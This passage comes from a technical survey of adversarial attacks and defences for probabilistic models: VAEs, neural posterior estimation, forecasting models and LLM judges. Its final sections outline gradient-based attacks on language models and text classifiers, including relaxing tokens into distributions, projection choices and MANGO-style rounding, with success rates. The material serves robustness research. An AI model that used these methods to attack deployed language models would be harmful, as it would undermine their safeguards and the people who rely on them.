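| 4 | 328 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 803 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

The attack on eight levels had the largest KL but did the least damage. Part of the increase in KL probably comes from adding up more levels. The same paper found the reverse problem in VAEs trained on FashionMNIST, where a stronger penalty on the latent code reduced the latent KL that attacks caused, but the attacked reconstructions still looked more like the target than like the original.

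In *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019), Willetts, Camuto and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they strengthened the regularisation of a hierarchical VAE. The attacker's final loss, based on the KL divergence to the target's code, grew by a factor of about ten million. The negative log-likelihood of the target image, which measures how badly the attack missed its goal, only doubled. An evaluation of a VAE should therefore report the damage to the reconstruction as well as the latent KL.

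### Regularised and hierarchical models

A β-VAE multiplies the KL penalty in training by a factor β greater than 1. This makes the codes noisier and forces similar codes to represent similar images, but it also worsens the reconstructions. In experiments by Kuzina and colleagues, the reconstruction error on MNIST rose from 579 for an ordinary VAE to 824 at β = 2 and 2,499 at β = 10.

A β-TCVAE instead penalises total correlation, a measure of how strongly the latent numbers depend on one another across the dataset. Willetts and colleagues added this penalty to a hierarchical VAE whose decoder uses every level of the code. The penalty had not helped when the decoder used only the lowest level, perhaps because the attacker then needed to control only that level. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers trained on the latent codes when an attacker moved each code towards that of an image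 from another class.

| Dataset | VAE | β-TCVAE | Hierarchical, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 15% | 46% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16% | 26% | 39% |

These attacks penalised the perturbation's size instead of setting a fixed limit on it. Willetts and his co-authors also report that the optimiser never moved far from the original image in attacks on the hierarchical model. They attribute this to the model's robustness, but masked gradients could have the same effect.

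Kuzina and colleagues found no consistent benefit from a single-level β-TCVAE under PGD with a hard budget. At a budget of 0.1, its reconstruction similarity on MNIST was 0.70, the same as for an ordinary VAE. On FashionMNIST it was 0.52, compared with 0.59 for the ordinary VAE. They did not test the hierarchical version with the β-TCVAE penalty. The attacks on NVAE show that a hierarchy alone does not make a VAE robust.

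### Certified bounds

Barrett and colleagues trained VAEs with a proven limit on how far a perturbation can change the reconstruction. They fixed the Lipschitz constant of each network, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Let a be this constant for the decoder and b for the encoder's mean, and hold the encoder's standard deviations σ fixed. The reconstruction is then more likely than not to stay within a distance r of the original reconstruction if

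‖δ‖₂ < √(r²/(2a²) − 4‖σ‖₂²) / b.

With r = 8 and ‖σ‖₂ = 0.1, the guarantee covers perturbations up to 0.22 when both constants are 5, but only up to 0.05 when both are 10. Barrett and his co-authors found that constants below about 5 harmed the reconstructions too much, while constants above 10 made the model no more robust than an ordinary VAE.

Kos and colleagues' latent attack used perturbations of about 3 on MNIST, more than ten times the larger guarantee. The models may be more robust than the guarantee suggests, and Barrett and his co-authors acknowledge that their bounds are often loose. In their tests with maximum-damage attacks, the constrained VAEs withstood larger perturbations on average than an ordinary VAE. Those measurements are accurate only if the attack found the worst perturbation.

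### Correcting the latent code

Kuzina and colleagues leave the trained VAE unchanged and correct the code after an attack. The encoder's Gaussian only approximates the true posterior, the distribution over codes that the decoder and the prior imply for a given image. The defence starts from the encoder's code for the attacked image and runs HMC, the Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method mentioned earlier for Bayesian networks, to move towards codes that are likely under the true posterior. The table shows results without and with HMC for attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The accuracy is that of a classifier trained on the latent codes.

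| Dataset | Reconstruction similarity under attack | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.70 → 0.88 | 90% → 76% | 8% → 25% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.59 → 0.66 | 78% → 56% | 0% → 14% |
| ColorMNIST, digit | 0.36 → 0.96 | 100% → 42% | 4% → 16% |

On images without an attack, the correction improved reconstructions but lowered classification accuracy on all three datasets. The abstract's claim that performance on these images does not decrease is therefore true only of the reconstructions. The correction is also slow. For NVAE on CelebA, 1,000 HMC steps increased the time per image from 0.4 to 63 seconds.

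Earlier work on encoders trained against PGD reported up to 94% digit accuracy on ColorMNIST at the same budget. Kuzina and her co-authors suspect a mistake in that work, because its reconstruction errors were about five times those of their own VAE.

The results in the table assume the attacker does not know about the correction. In a separate test, the attacker included HMC in the attack, and the reconstructions stayed about as similar to each other as the input images were. Each step of this attack ran a new random chain, so the gradient from one step was a poor guide to the next. Attackers have overcome other random defences by averaging gradients over several runs, but the paper does not report trying this. The gradients were still of some use, since at very large budgets the attack changed a 4 into a readable 0 or 9.

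### Why the lemma does not explain the defence

The theoretical argument for this defence uses a lemma that the KL divergence between the true posteriors for the clean and perturbed images is o(‖δ‖), meaning that the divergence shrinks faster than the perturbation. In the proof, the first-order term vanishes by the same cancellation that gave a zero gradient at the clean input in an earlier section.

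That cancellation applies to any smooth output distribution, including the encoder's own Gaussian. For small perturbations, the encoder's KL is

D ≈ ½ Σⱼ [ (Δμⱼ/σⱼ)² + 2(Δσⱼ/σⱼ)² ],

where Δμⱼ and Δσⱼ are the changes in the mean and standard deviation. Both changes are roughly proportional to δ, so this KL is also o(‖δ‖). The lemma therefore does not show that the true posterior is more stable than the encoder. To show that, one must compare the constants that multiply the squared perturbation.

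A two-pixel example shows how different these constants can be. Suppose the decoder maps a single latent number z to the image (z, 0), with pixel noise of standard deviation 0.1. With a standard Gaussian prior, the true posterior has mean 0.99x₁ and standard deviation 0.0995, and doesn't depend on the second pixel. If that pixel is 0 in every training image, an encoder with mean 0.99x₁ + 5x₂ and the same standard deviation matches the true posterior on all the training data.

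Now an attacker raises the second pixel by 0.1. The true posterior does not change, but the encoder's mean moves by 0.5, which gives a KL divergence of 12.6 and brightens the first pixel of the reconstruction by 0.5. Both distributions satisfy the lemma. HMC would undo this attack because it samples from the true posterior.

More generally, if the decoder assumes Gaussian pixel noise with standard deviation s, the KL divergence between the true posteriors for the clean and perturbed images is approximately δᵀCδ/(2s⁴), where C is the covariance of the decoded images when codes are drawn from the clean image's true posterior. The divergence is small when δ is noise unlike anything the decoder produces, and larger when δ turns one plausible reconstruction into another.

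Kuzina and colleagues also give some direct evidence that the correction works as intended. In 500 attacks on MNIST, HMC moved the codes towards higher density under the clean image's true posterior. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.029), but this test does not compare the constants either.

The paper's final theorem bounds the total variation distance between the distribution of the corrected codes and the encoder's output for the clean image. The bound includes the term √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence from the encoder's output to the true posterior at the clean image. If D is 2 or more, this term alone reaches 1, the largest possible total variation distance, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee unless the encoder is already accurate. The lemma holds only for very small perturbations, whereas an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 on MNIST allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of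 up to 5.6.

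## Attacks on density estimators whose divergence must be sampled

Scientists often have a simulator that turns parameters into data, and need to infer the parameters from data. For example, an epidemic model turns an infection rate and a recovery rate into a curve of case numbers. Given a prior distribution over the parameters θ and an observation x, Bayes' theorem defines the posterior p(θ|x), which describes how probable each parameter value is once x is known.

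MCMC can draw samples from the posterior, but the user must rerun it for every new observation. Amortised Bayesian inference does most of the computation once, in advance. Its most common form is neural posterior estimation (NPE). The user draws parameters θ from the prior, simulates an observation x for each, and trains a conditional density estimator q(θ|x) to minimise the average of −log q(θ|x) over these pairs. A single pass through the trained network then gives an approximate posterior for any new observation.

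With unlimited simulations and a flexible enough network, this training recovers the exact posterior, but only for observations that the simulator can produce. An attacker can perturb the observation to maximise D(q(·|x) ‖ q(·|x + δ)), as in an attack on a VAE encoder. But NPE usually returns a normalizing flow, for which this divergence has no exact formula.

### Estimating the divergence

A flow can draw samples and compute the density of any point, which is enough for a Monte Carlo estimate. The forward KL is an average under the clean output,

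D = E[log q(θ|x) − log q(θ|x + δ)], with θ drawn from q(·|x),

so the attacker draws N samples θᵢ from the clean output and computes

D ≈ (1/N) Σ [log q(θᵢ|x) − log q(θᵢ|x + δ)].

This estimate is correct on average for any N, but it can be very noisy. Suppose both outputs are Gaussians with the same width and the attack has moved the mean by one standard deviation. The true KL divergence is then 0.5, and the estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√N, which is 0.45 for five samples and 0.06 for 256. With five samples, the estimate is negative about 13% of the time, even though a KL divergence cannot be negative.

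The samples come from the clean output, which δ does not change, so the gradient passes only through the density:

−(1/N) Σ ∇ log q(θᵢ|x + δ).

The exact gradient is zero at the clean input, as an earlier section showed, but the sampled gradient is not. The sampled gradient has mean zero and covariance F/N, where F is the Fisher information matrix of the input, so a sampled attack can leave the clean input without a random start. Its first step tends to lie along the eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues, but the sign of the step along each one is random.

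The same noise hides the true gradient while the perturbation is small. Moving a distance c along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ gives a gradient of λc, and the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of about √(λ/N). The gradient exceeds the noise only when the divergence, ½λc², exceeds 1/(2N). With five samples per step, that threshold is 0.1. If no allowed perturbation causes a divergence of 0.1, five-sample PGD will do little better than a random walk, and the model may look more stable than it is.

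### Gradients through the samples or around them

The reverse KL averages under the perturbed output, so the samples themselves depend on δ. The attacker can account for this in two ways.

Reparameterisation writes each sample as a smooth function of the input and of noise η that does not depend on the input. For a Gaussian output, the sample is θ = μ(x + δ) + σ(x + δ)η. A flow already has this form. The attacker holds η fixed and differentiates the sample with respect to δ.

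The score-function method leaves the samples alone and differentiates their probabilities. For any function f of the output,

∇E[f(θ)] = E[f(θ) ∇ log q(θ|x + δ)].

The score-function estimator works even when the outputs are discrete or f has no derivative, but its estimates are usually much noisier than those from reparameterisation. Suppose the output is Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, the mean rises by 1 when the input rises by 1, and the attacker wants the gradient of the mean, which is exactly 1. Reparameterisation gives 1 from every sample. A single score-function sample has a standard deviation of about 10, and an average over 50 samples still has a standard deviation of 1.4. Subtracting the constant 10 from f, which here is the output itself, leaves the expected gradient unchanged and reduces the standard deviation of the average to 0.2.

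### Why the final value needs fresh samples

An attacker who uses the same samples to choose a perturbation and to report its divergence will overstate the damage. Suppose two opposite perturbations each move the mean by one standard deviation, so each has a true divergence of 0.5. If the attacker estimates both divergences from the same five samples and reports the larger estimate, the reported value averages 0.86. The largest of 200 independent five-sample estimates of a divergence of 0.5 averages about 1.7.

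Drawing new samples once the perturbation is final removes this bias. The evaluation should also use many more samples than the search did, because a few can miss rare outcomes. Suppose the clean output has 1% of its probability in a second peak, and the attack lowers the density there by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰. This adds about 10 to the forward KL, but five samples miss the peak 95% of the time, and 256 samples miss it 8% of the time.

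When the density is itself an average, as in a Bayesian neural network, more outer samples do not remove the bias in a simple estimate of the KL divergence. The divergence needs the logarithm of that average. If two equally likely sets of weights give an outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the correct logarithm is log 0.5 = −0.69, but an attacker who draws one set of weights at a time and averages the logarithms gets −1.20. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) notes that plain sample averages give biased gradients for this reason, and its algorithm uses sample sizes that double from one level to the next. For attacks on a predicted mean, the gradient is a product of two expectations, so the paper estimates each with independent samples.

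### Six simulators under attack

The main study of PGD against amortised inference is by Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023), *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*. They chose six simulators with fairly high-dimensional data, to give the attacker more room:

| Simulator | Parameters | Observation | Largest ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Gaussian | 10 | 10 numbers | 2.13 |
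| Predators and prey (Lotka-Volterra) | 4 | 2 populations at 50 times | 0.39 |
| Digits from a VAE's decoder | 3 | 784 pixels | 0.50 |
| Nerve cell (Hodgkin-Huxley) | 7 | Voltage at 200 times | 36.54 |
| Epidemic (SIR) | 2 | Infections at 50 times | 0.60 |
| Epidemic on a map (spatial SIR) | 2 | 30 × 30 grid | 0.45 |

The budgets ranged from 0.1 to 2 times the average standard deviation of each simulator's data. Because the ℓ2 norm covers the whole observation, even the largest budget can be small compared with the simulator's own noise. For example, the digit simulator adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each of 784 pixels, so the noise typically has an ℓ2 norm of 1.4, about three times that of the largest attack.

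Gloeckler and colleagues trained a flow on 100,000 simulations per task and attacked 10,000 held-out observations. Each attack took 200 PGD steps to maximise the forward KL, with five samples per step. It kept every value within the range of the test data. They measured the final divergence with 256 samples. As a control, they added random noise of the same size to each observation.

PGD raised the divergence more than random noise did on every task and at every budget. On all tasks except the linear Gaussian one, the difference was several orders of magnitude. Many of the perturbations were hardly visible in plots of the data.

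They also measured coverage, which is how often a region of the posterior contains the parameters that generated the data. A 90% region should contain them 90% of the time. Under strong attacks, the networks became overconfident about wrong parameter values, and coverage fell much further than under random noise.

### The correct posterior moves too

A change in the observation is also a change in the evidence, so even a perfect network should change its answer. Suppose that θ has a standard Gaussian prior and that x equals θ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The exact posterior has mean 0.990x and standard deviation 0.0995. If an attacker adds 0.1 to x, the posterior mean moves by 0.099, which gives a KL divergence of

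0.099² / (2 × 0.0995²) ≈ 0.495 nats,

where a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. Coverage falls as well. The exact 90% interval now contains the original parameter only 74% of the time, although the inference contains no error. Neither number can show by itself that a network has failed.

The linear Gaussian task makes it possible to compare an attacked network with the exact answer. In an appendix, Gloeckler and colleagues prove that the quadratic approximation ½δᵀFδ is exact for this task, so no attack within an ℓ2 budget ε can exceed ½λ₁ε², where λ₁ is again the largest eigenvalue of F. In this task, each observed value is a parameter multiplied by a random number a, plus noise of standard deviation 0.1. The corresponding eigenvalue is

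a² / (0.01(a² + 0.01)),

which is 50 for a = 0.1, 99 for a = 1 and never more than 100. Most of the ten eigenvalues are therefore nearly equal, which explains why random noise did almost as much damage as PGD. With the largest budget, the exact posterior can move by up to about 227 nats.

Attacks on most networks trained with many simulations came close to this theoretical limit. Attacks on networks trained with too few simulations could have much larger effects, because these networks had learned an incorrect mapping from data to posterior. Attacks on mixture models and on neural spline flows, another type of flow, were weaker. The researchers suggest that these models may have been too smooth or the attack too weak.

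A posterior predictive check can detect errors without access to the exact posterior. The evaluator draws parameters from the network's posterior for the perturbed observation, runs the simulator on them and compares the results with that observation. If the network's posterior is accurate, the simulations should resemble the perturbed observation. In the examples that Gloeckler and colleagues plot, the simulations resemble neither the perturbed observation nor the clean one.

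This check can miss other errors. In the one-parameter example, if a network returned the right mean but a tenth of the right standard deviation, its simulated data would have a standard deviation of 0.1005, compared with 0.141 for the exact posterior, and would still look plausible. The check can also miss a network that finds one good set of parameters and ignores others that fit equally well.

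Where the likelihood is available, MCMC gives a more direct test because it approximates the correct posterior for the perturbed observation. Gloeckler and colleagues ran it on the SIR, digit and Lotka-Volterra tasks, using 100 parallel chains and a second sampling stage to refine the result. They compared the networks' posterior estimates with the MCMC posteriors on 100 pairs of clean and perturbed observations. The networks were fairly accurate on clean data but much worse on perturbed data.

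The comparison also showed how much of the shift was a correct response to the changed observation. On the digit task, the correct posterior hardly changed, so the network caused nearly all of the damage. On the SIR task, the correct posterior also changed substantially. One attack on this task made infections rise again at the end of an outbreak that had almost died out, which the simulator cannot produce. An exact posterior still exists for a perturbed observation that no longer fits the simulator, but it may not describe anything real.

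An attacker can also distort an exact posterior by changing the data it is computed from. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) deletes or duplicates data points in a linear regression to move the estimate of one coefficient towards zero while changing the rest of the posterior as little as possible. Manipulating 20% of the points was enough to make the posterior overlap substantially with the attacker's target.

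### Other objectives and other networks

Gloeckler and colleagues repeated the attack with three other objectives. Reverse KL was not clearly better or worse than forward KL, and the two differed noticeably only at larger budgets.

The second alternative was the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance that compares samples from two distributions using a similarity function called a kernel. Because it needs only samples, it also works on models that cannot compute a density. With ten samples per estimate, the MMD attack performed similarly to the KL attack on some tasks but was much weaker on Lotka-Volterra and SIR. The researchers suspect the kernel was badly chosen, since its gradient vanishes when the distributions are far apart relative to the kernel's width.

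The third attack minimised the density of the true parameters. As expected, it lowered coverage strongly, because coverage depends on whether the posterior contains those parameters. The attack requires the true parameters, which an attacker knows only for simulated data.

Different types of density estimator were about equally vulnerable. However, the attacks on Gaussian estimators used the exact formula for the KL divergence, while the attacks on flows estimated it from five noisy samples, so the flows may be more vulnerable than this comparison suggests.

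The observations that were easiest to attack differed between estimators, which suggests that the attacks exploit weaknesses of individual networks. Testing perturbations made for one network on another network would check this more directly. Many of the vulnerable observations came from parameter values with plenty of training data, so a shortage of simulations cannot fully explain the vulnerability.

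### A neuroscience simulator

The largest experiment used a simulator of the pyloric network, a small circuit of neurons in the crab *Cancer borealis* that produces a rhythm in the stomach. The model has 31 parameters, with eight membrane conductances for each of three neurons and one parameter for each of seven synapses. Each observation is three voltage traces of 800 values each.

Gloeckler and colleagues ran eight million simulations, discarded the physiologically implausible ones, and trained a network on the remaining 750,000. Simulations from the network's posterior closely matched the clean recording but not the attacked one, for which the posterior was also overconfident. A network trained with the defence described below gave similar posteriors for clean and attacked recordings, and its simulations matched both.

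### Penalising the Fisher information

Adversarial training and TRADES both run PGD on every training example, which is expensive when each step needs samples. Gloeckler and colleagues instead penalised the Fisher information of the input directly. Computing the largest eigenvalue λ₁ is slow, so they used the trace of F, the sum of all its eigenvalues, which is never smaller than λ₁. Their training loss is the average of

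−log q(θ|x) + β · tr(F),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The trace equals the average of ‖∇ₓ log q(θ|x)‖² over parameters drawn from the network's own output, so the method never has to build the matrix. It uses five samples per observation and smooths the penalty's gradient with a moving average over training steps.

The table gives average training times for a flow with 100,000 simulations:

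| Training | Seconds | Relative to plain NPE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain NPE | 60 | 1 |
| Fisher penalty | 250 | 4 |
| Adversarial training | 770 | 13 |
| TRADES | 2,790 | 47 |

The penalty reduced the attacked divergence about as much as the two methods that need more computation. In a separate test with a Gaussian estimator on the digit task, penalising the exact largest eigenvalue took five hours, compared with under two minutes for the approximate trace. Averaging the outputs of ten networks, or training on randomly perturbed data, hardly helped.

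The penalised networks were underconfident, meaning that their regions contained the true parameters more often than they should. The one-parameter example shows why. Suppose that the network returns a Gaussian with mean wx and standard deviation s. Its Fisher information is w²/s², so training can lower the penalty by reacting less to the data or by reporting a wider posterior. The loss can be minimised exactly:

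| | No penalty | β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| Reported standard deviation s | 0.0995 | 0.140 |
| Actual size of the errors | 0.0995 | 0.100 |
| Coverage of the 90% interval | 90% | 98% |
| Shift of the mean when x rises by 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| KL divergence when x rises by 0.1 | 0.495 | 0.245 |

The penalty halves the KL divergence, but the mean moves almost as far as before. Nearly all of the apparent gain comes from the wider posterior. The penalised network is also more stable than the exact posterior, so in this example a lower divergence means a less accurate answer. The pyloric simulations and the MCMC comparison indicate that a flow attacked on a hard simulator may also gain real stability. In the MCMC comparison, the penalty brought the networks closer to the correct posterior on attacked data but moved them further from it on clean data.

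The paper is inconsistent about whether more data would remove the bias. Its main text says the penalty changes the posterior even with infinite training data, while an appendix concludes that the excess variance in a Gaussian model disappears. The appendix sums the likelihood loss over simulations but averages the penalty, so the penalty becomes negligible as the number of simulations grows. The training algorithm averages both, so the bias remains, as in the example above.

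For moderate values of β, the networks became much more stable with little loss of accuracy on clean data. As β grows very large, the output approaches the prior regardless of the observation. Some scientists prefer underconfident posteriors to overconfident ones, but Gloeckler and colleagues point out that posteriors that are always too wide slow learning from data.

### Attacks on probabilistic forecasts

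Forecasting models have a similar sampling problem. DeepAR, a model in Amazon's SageMaker toolkit, predicts a Gaussian distribution for the next value of a time series. To forecast further ahead, it draws a value from that Gaussian, feeds it back in as if it had been observed, and repeats. Although each step is Gaussian, the distribution several steps ahead has no closed form.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) attacked models of this kind. They chose a statistic of the forecast, such as the expected price in ten days, and searched for a small change to the past data that would move the statistic to a target value. They penalised the size of the perturbation, ran the attack with several penalty strengths, and kept the best result within the budget. They used projection only to keep prices positive.

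The researchers used 50 samples for each gradient as a compromise. For a fixed total number of samples, using fewer per step made the attack converge faster but changed the final loss. Measuring the forecasts accurately took far more samples. On stock data, forecast quality kept improving up to about 10,000 samples.

They compared reparameterisation with the score-function method on S&P 500 share prices, with 241 daily prices as input and ten as output. With a budget of 0.1 on the relative changes in price, reparameterisation changed a buy or sell decision to the attacker's choice in 16% more cases. The paper's score-function formula does not subtract a constant from the statistic to reduce noise, and doing so might have narrowed this gap.

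Dang-Nhu and colleagues also attacked a trading strategy that buys the shares with the highest predicted returns and sells those with the lowest. A budget of 0.016, equivalent to changing 100 of the 241 prices by 0.16% each, was enough to turn the strategy's profit into a loss. This shows how sensitive the model is, but it overstates what a real market manipulator could do, because the attack perturbed every input and set each target using the share's actual future return, which is unknown at the time of trading.

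The electricity model predicted the next day's hourly use from a week of hourly measurements. With a budget of 1.0, the attack lowered the forecast for a chosen hour by at least 20% in 70% of cases. With a budget of 0.8, the median forecast fell by 20% when the attacker tried to lower it and rose by about 15% when the attacker tried to raise it.

These attacks aim to change an expected value, regardless of the rest of the distribution. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) proposed a broader definition of robustness, under which every sufficiently small change to the input must move the distribution at each future time by less than a set Wasserstein distance. The definition also covers other changes, such as adding one false observation at the end of the series. It treats each future time separately, so it misses changes in how values at different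 times depend on one another. The paper used randomised smoothing, which averages a model's outputs over random changes to its input, to give forecasters guarantees of this kind.

### Robust inference methods since 2025

Most recent work on robust amortised inference addresses a problem related to adversarial attacks, namely accidental errors such as outliers or a simulator that omits part of reality. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a paper on a software package for amortised inference, explains that when real data differ from the simulations, a network's output may no longer correspond to any coherent Bayesian update. By contrast, MCMC would still sample the posterior of the stated model. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) lists three common remedies: summary statistics that resist outliers, generalised losses, and explicit models of the error between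 simulated and real data.

Three methods show different approaches:

- Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, also train on real observations whose parameters are unknown. For an exact posterior, p(x|θ)p(θ)/q(θ|x) has the same value for every θ, so they penalise its variation.
- O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, use several real observations to learn how the simulator differs from reality.
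- Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, leave the trained network alone and adjust the summary statistics of each new observation before the network receives them.

All three abstracts report better results on real data or on data that differ from the simulations, but none mentions a test against PGD. Such a test would need to be adaptive. An attack on Khoo and colleagues' method would have to pass through the adjustment step, as the successful attack on PixelDefend passed through its clean-up step.

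Unlike the Fisher penalty, the self-consistency penalty keeps the exact posterior as its target and does not reward a posterior that is too wide. In one test with a ten-dimensional Gaussian model whose prior was centred on 0, the posterior from plain NPE collapsed to almost zero variance when the observations had a mean of 2 or more. With the penalty, the posterior remained accurate beyond a mean of 3. The proof allows unlabelled observations from any source, so attacked observations could in principle be used too. But Mishra and colleagues measure the variation only at parameters drawn from the network's own output, so the penalty is zero if the network misses one of the posterior's two separate peaks and represents the other correctly.

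Other results concern different threats. *Amortised and provably-robust simulation-based inference* (2026) studies neural likelihood estimation, in which the network learns the likelihood instead of the posterior. It proves that contaminating even a tiny fraction of the data can distort the resulting posterior without limit, and offers a method that bounds the effect of contamination. The contaminated values may be arbitrarily extreme, whereas PGD changes many values slightly. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) addresses uncertainty about the prior, not changes to the observation.

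Resistance to random contamination is weak evidence of resistance to PGD. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) found that adding outliers to the training data made networks less sensitive to outliers. But when Gloeckler and colleagues trained networks on randomly perturbed observations, the networks remained almost as vulnerable to PGD as before.

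## When the perturbed object is itself a probability distribution

The attacks so far change an input and measure how far the output distribution moves. Other attacks change or control a distribution directly. This distribution may be a single list of probabilities, the distribution a set of inputs is drawn from, or the frequencies with which a model predicts each class.

### Two ways back to the simplex

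The entries of a probability vector are nonnegative and sum to 1. The set of all such vectors is the probability simplex. With three outcomes, it is a triangle whose corners are the one-hot vectors. A gradient step usually moves the vector off the simplex, so PGD must project it back.

Suppose a step ends at (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), whose entries sum to 1.5. The Euclidean projection returns the point on the simplex closest in straight-line distance. Like the soft thresholding used for ℓ1 budgets, it subtracts the same amount from every entry and sets negative results to zero. Here it subtracts 0.2, which gives (0.7, 0.3, 0).

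The KL projection minimises a version of the KL divergence that also applies to vectors that do not sum to 1. Its solution divides every entry by the total, which gives (0.6, 0.33, 0.07). This keeps the ratios between the entries and never turns a positive entry into zero. It fails if the step has made an entry negative, so attackers usually combine it with a step that multiplies instead of adding:

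pᵢ ← pᵢ exp(ηgᵢ) / Z,

where g is the gradient, η the step size and Z the total that makes the new entries sum to 1. This is the exponentiated gradient method. To minimise a loss, the sign of η changes.

*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) argues that Euclidean projection suits probabilities poorly, especially near the edge of the simplex, where many entries should be zero or almost zero. Euclidean projection and exponentiated gradient do behave very differently there. For example, with the vector (0.6, 0.399, 0.001), a gradient of (0, 0, 1) and a step size of 0.3, the Euclidean method raises the last probability from 0.1% to 20%, while exponentiated gradient raises it to 0.13%. Exponentiated gradient also never changes an entry that is exactly zero, so it cannot move from a one-hot vector.

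### Perturbing the labels that people gave

Language models often grade text in place of people, who may disagree about the right grade. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained such judges to reproduce the whole distribution of human labels. With few annotators, that distribution is only a rough estimate. They therefore trained each judge on the worst label distribution near the observed one, which they found with PGD:

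maximise D(p′‖q) over p′ in the simplex, subject to ‖p′ − p‖₂ ≤ ε.

Here p is the observed label distribution and q is the judge's prediction. The text doesn't change during the attack, so q is fixed. Each attack took five steps of size 0.05, and after every step a convex solver found the closest point that satisfied both constraints. Even the largest ε, 0.25, is smaller than the 0.28 that p moves when one of five annotators changes their vote.

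Like a targeted attack, this attack can start at the clean vector p. But D(p′‖q) is convex in p′, meaning that its value at a mixture of two vectors is at most the same mixture of its values at those vectors. Its maximum therefore lies at an extreme point of the allowed region, a point that is not a mixture of two other allowed points. The extreme points here are the vectors at the full distance ε from p and any one-hot vectors within the budget.

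PGD can stop at a local maximum of the divergence that is not the largest one. Suppose there are two labels, all the annotators chose the first, and the judge returns (0.99, 0.01). The divergence is 0.01 at the starting point, p = (1, 0), and 0.36 at the other end of the allowed range, (0.82, 0.18). A small move away from (1, 0) lowers the divergence, so PGD stays there. With only two labels, comparing the two ends would give the exact maximum.

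The table shows the average divergence between human labels and the judge's predictions, where lower is better. The MNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and SummEval contains ratings of news summaries.

| Training | Qwen2.5, MNLI | Qwen2.5, SummEval | LLaMA3.1, MNLI | LLaMA3.1, SummEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label only | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| With a KL loss | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
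| With a KL loss and PGD on the labels | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.51 |

On MNLI, the KL loss accounts for most of the improvement. On SummEval, PGD on the labels contributes more.

Chen and colleagues also tested robustness by randomly perturbing the test labels. At the strongest perturbation, the divergence on SummEval rose by 0.087 for the judge trained with PGD and by 0.096 for the one trained without it. On the other three datasets, the two increases differed by at most 0.001. PGD therefore mainly improved the fit to the original labels and did little to reduce sensitivity to label noise. This may be because the loss gradient with respect to the judge's scores is q − p′, which grows as the attack moves p′ away from q. Training with PGD may then act partly like raising the learning rate.

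### Text as a row of distributions

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD cannot change a token by a small amount, so a common workaround, called a relaxation, replaces the token at each position with a probability distribution over the vocabulary. The model's first layer normally maps each token to a list of numbers, its embedding. For a distribution, it returns the average of the embeddings, weighted by the probabilities, and the rest of the model works as before. The attacker can then compute a gradient for every probability at every position.

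The method is also useful outside adversarial attacks. Hoang, Haffari and Cohn (2017), in *Decoding as Continuous Optimization in Neural Machine Translation*, used exponentiated gradient to search for the most probable translation of a sentence. They observed that the method favours distributions with high entropy, which spread probability over many words. A simple case shows how strong this preference is. If the search starts from equal probabilities and the gradient g never changes, the distribution after t steps is the one that minimises

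g·p − H(p)/(ηt),

where H is the entropy. The preference for high entropy therefore fades as the search goes on.

*Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025) combines the same update with a KL projection that makes the probabilities at each position sum to 1. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) uses the Euclidean projection, which sets most probabilities to exactly zero. In one example, about 10 of roughly 65,000 tokens remained possible at each position.

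Those zeros are a problem for training a network by differentiating through the search, because no gradient passes through an entry that the projection has clipped. For this reason, *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks* (2017) rejects the Euclidean projection and considers a KL-based update instead.

### The loss from rounding

The attacker eventually has to convert the probabilities back into text, usually by taking the most probable token at each position. This rounding can undo the attack. Suppose a text has two positions, the vocabulary has two tokens with embeddings −1 and 1, and the attacker wants to minimise the square of the sum of the two embeddings. If both tokens are equally probable at each position, the average embeddings are zero and so is the loss. If the attacker breaks both ties by choosing the token with embedding 1, the loss rises to 4. If the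 attacker instead rounds only the first position to that token and then optimises again, the second position moves to the token with embedding −1, and the loss returns to zero.

Gaiński and Bałazy (2023), in *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far*, used this idea to build MANGO, an attack on text classifiers. MANGO rounds one position at a time and re-optimises the others after each rounding. It starts with the position whose distribution has the highest entropy, since rounding it changes the text most and the remaining positions can still compensate. When they instead rounded all positions at once, the loss before rounding was the lowest of the three methods they compared, but it rose sharply after rounding.

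The third method comes from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021). It repeatedly draws random samples that are close to one-hot vectors, so the loss it minimises is closer to the loss on real text. The table shows the accuracy of BERT classifiers under the three attacks, on examples from the classifiers' training data.

| Task | No attack | Rounding all at once | Near-one-hot samples | One at a time (MANGO) |
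|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 99.6% | 43.7% | 12.9% | 2.7% |
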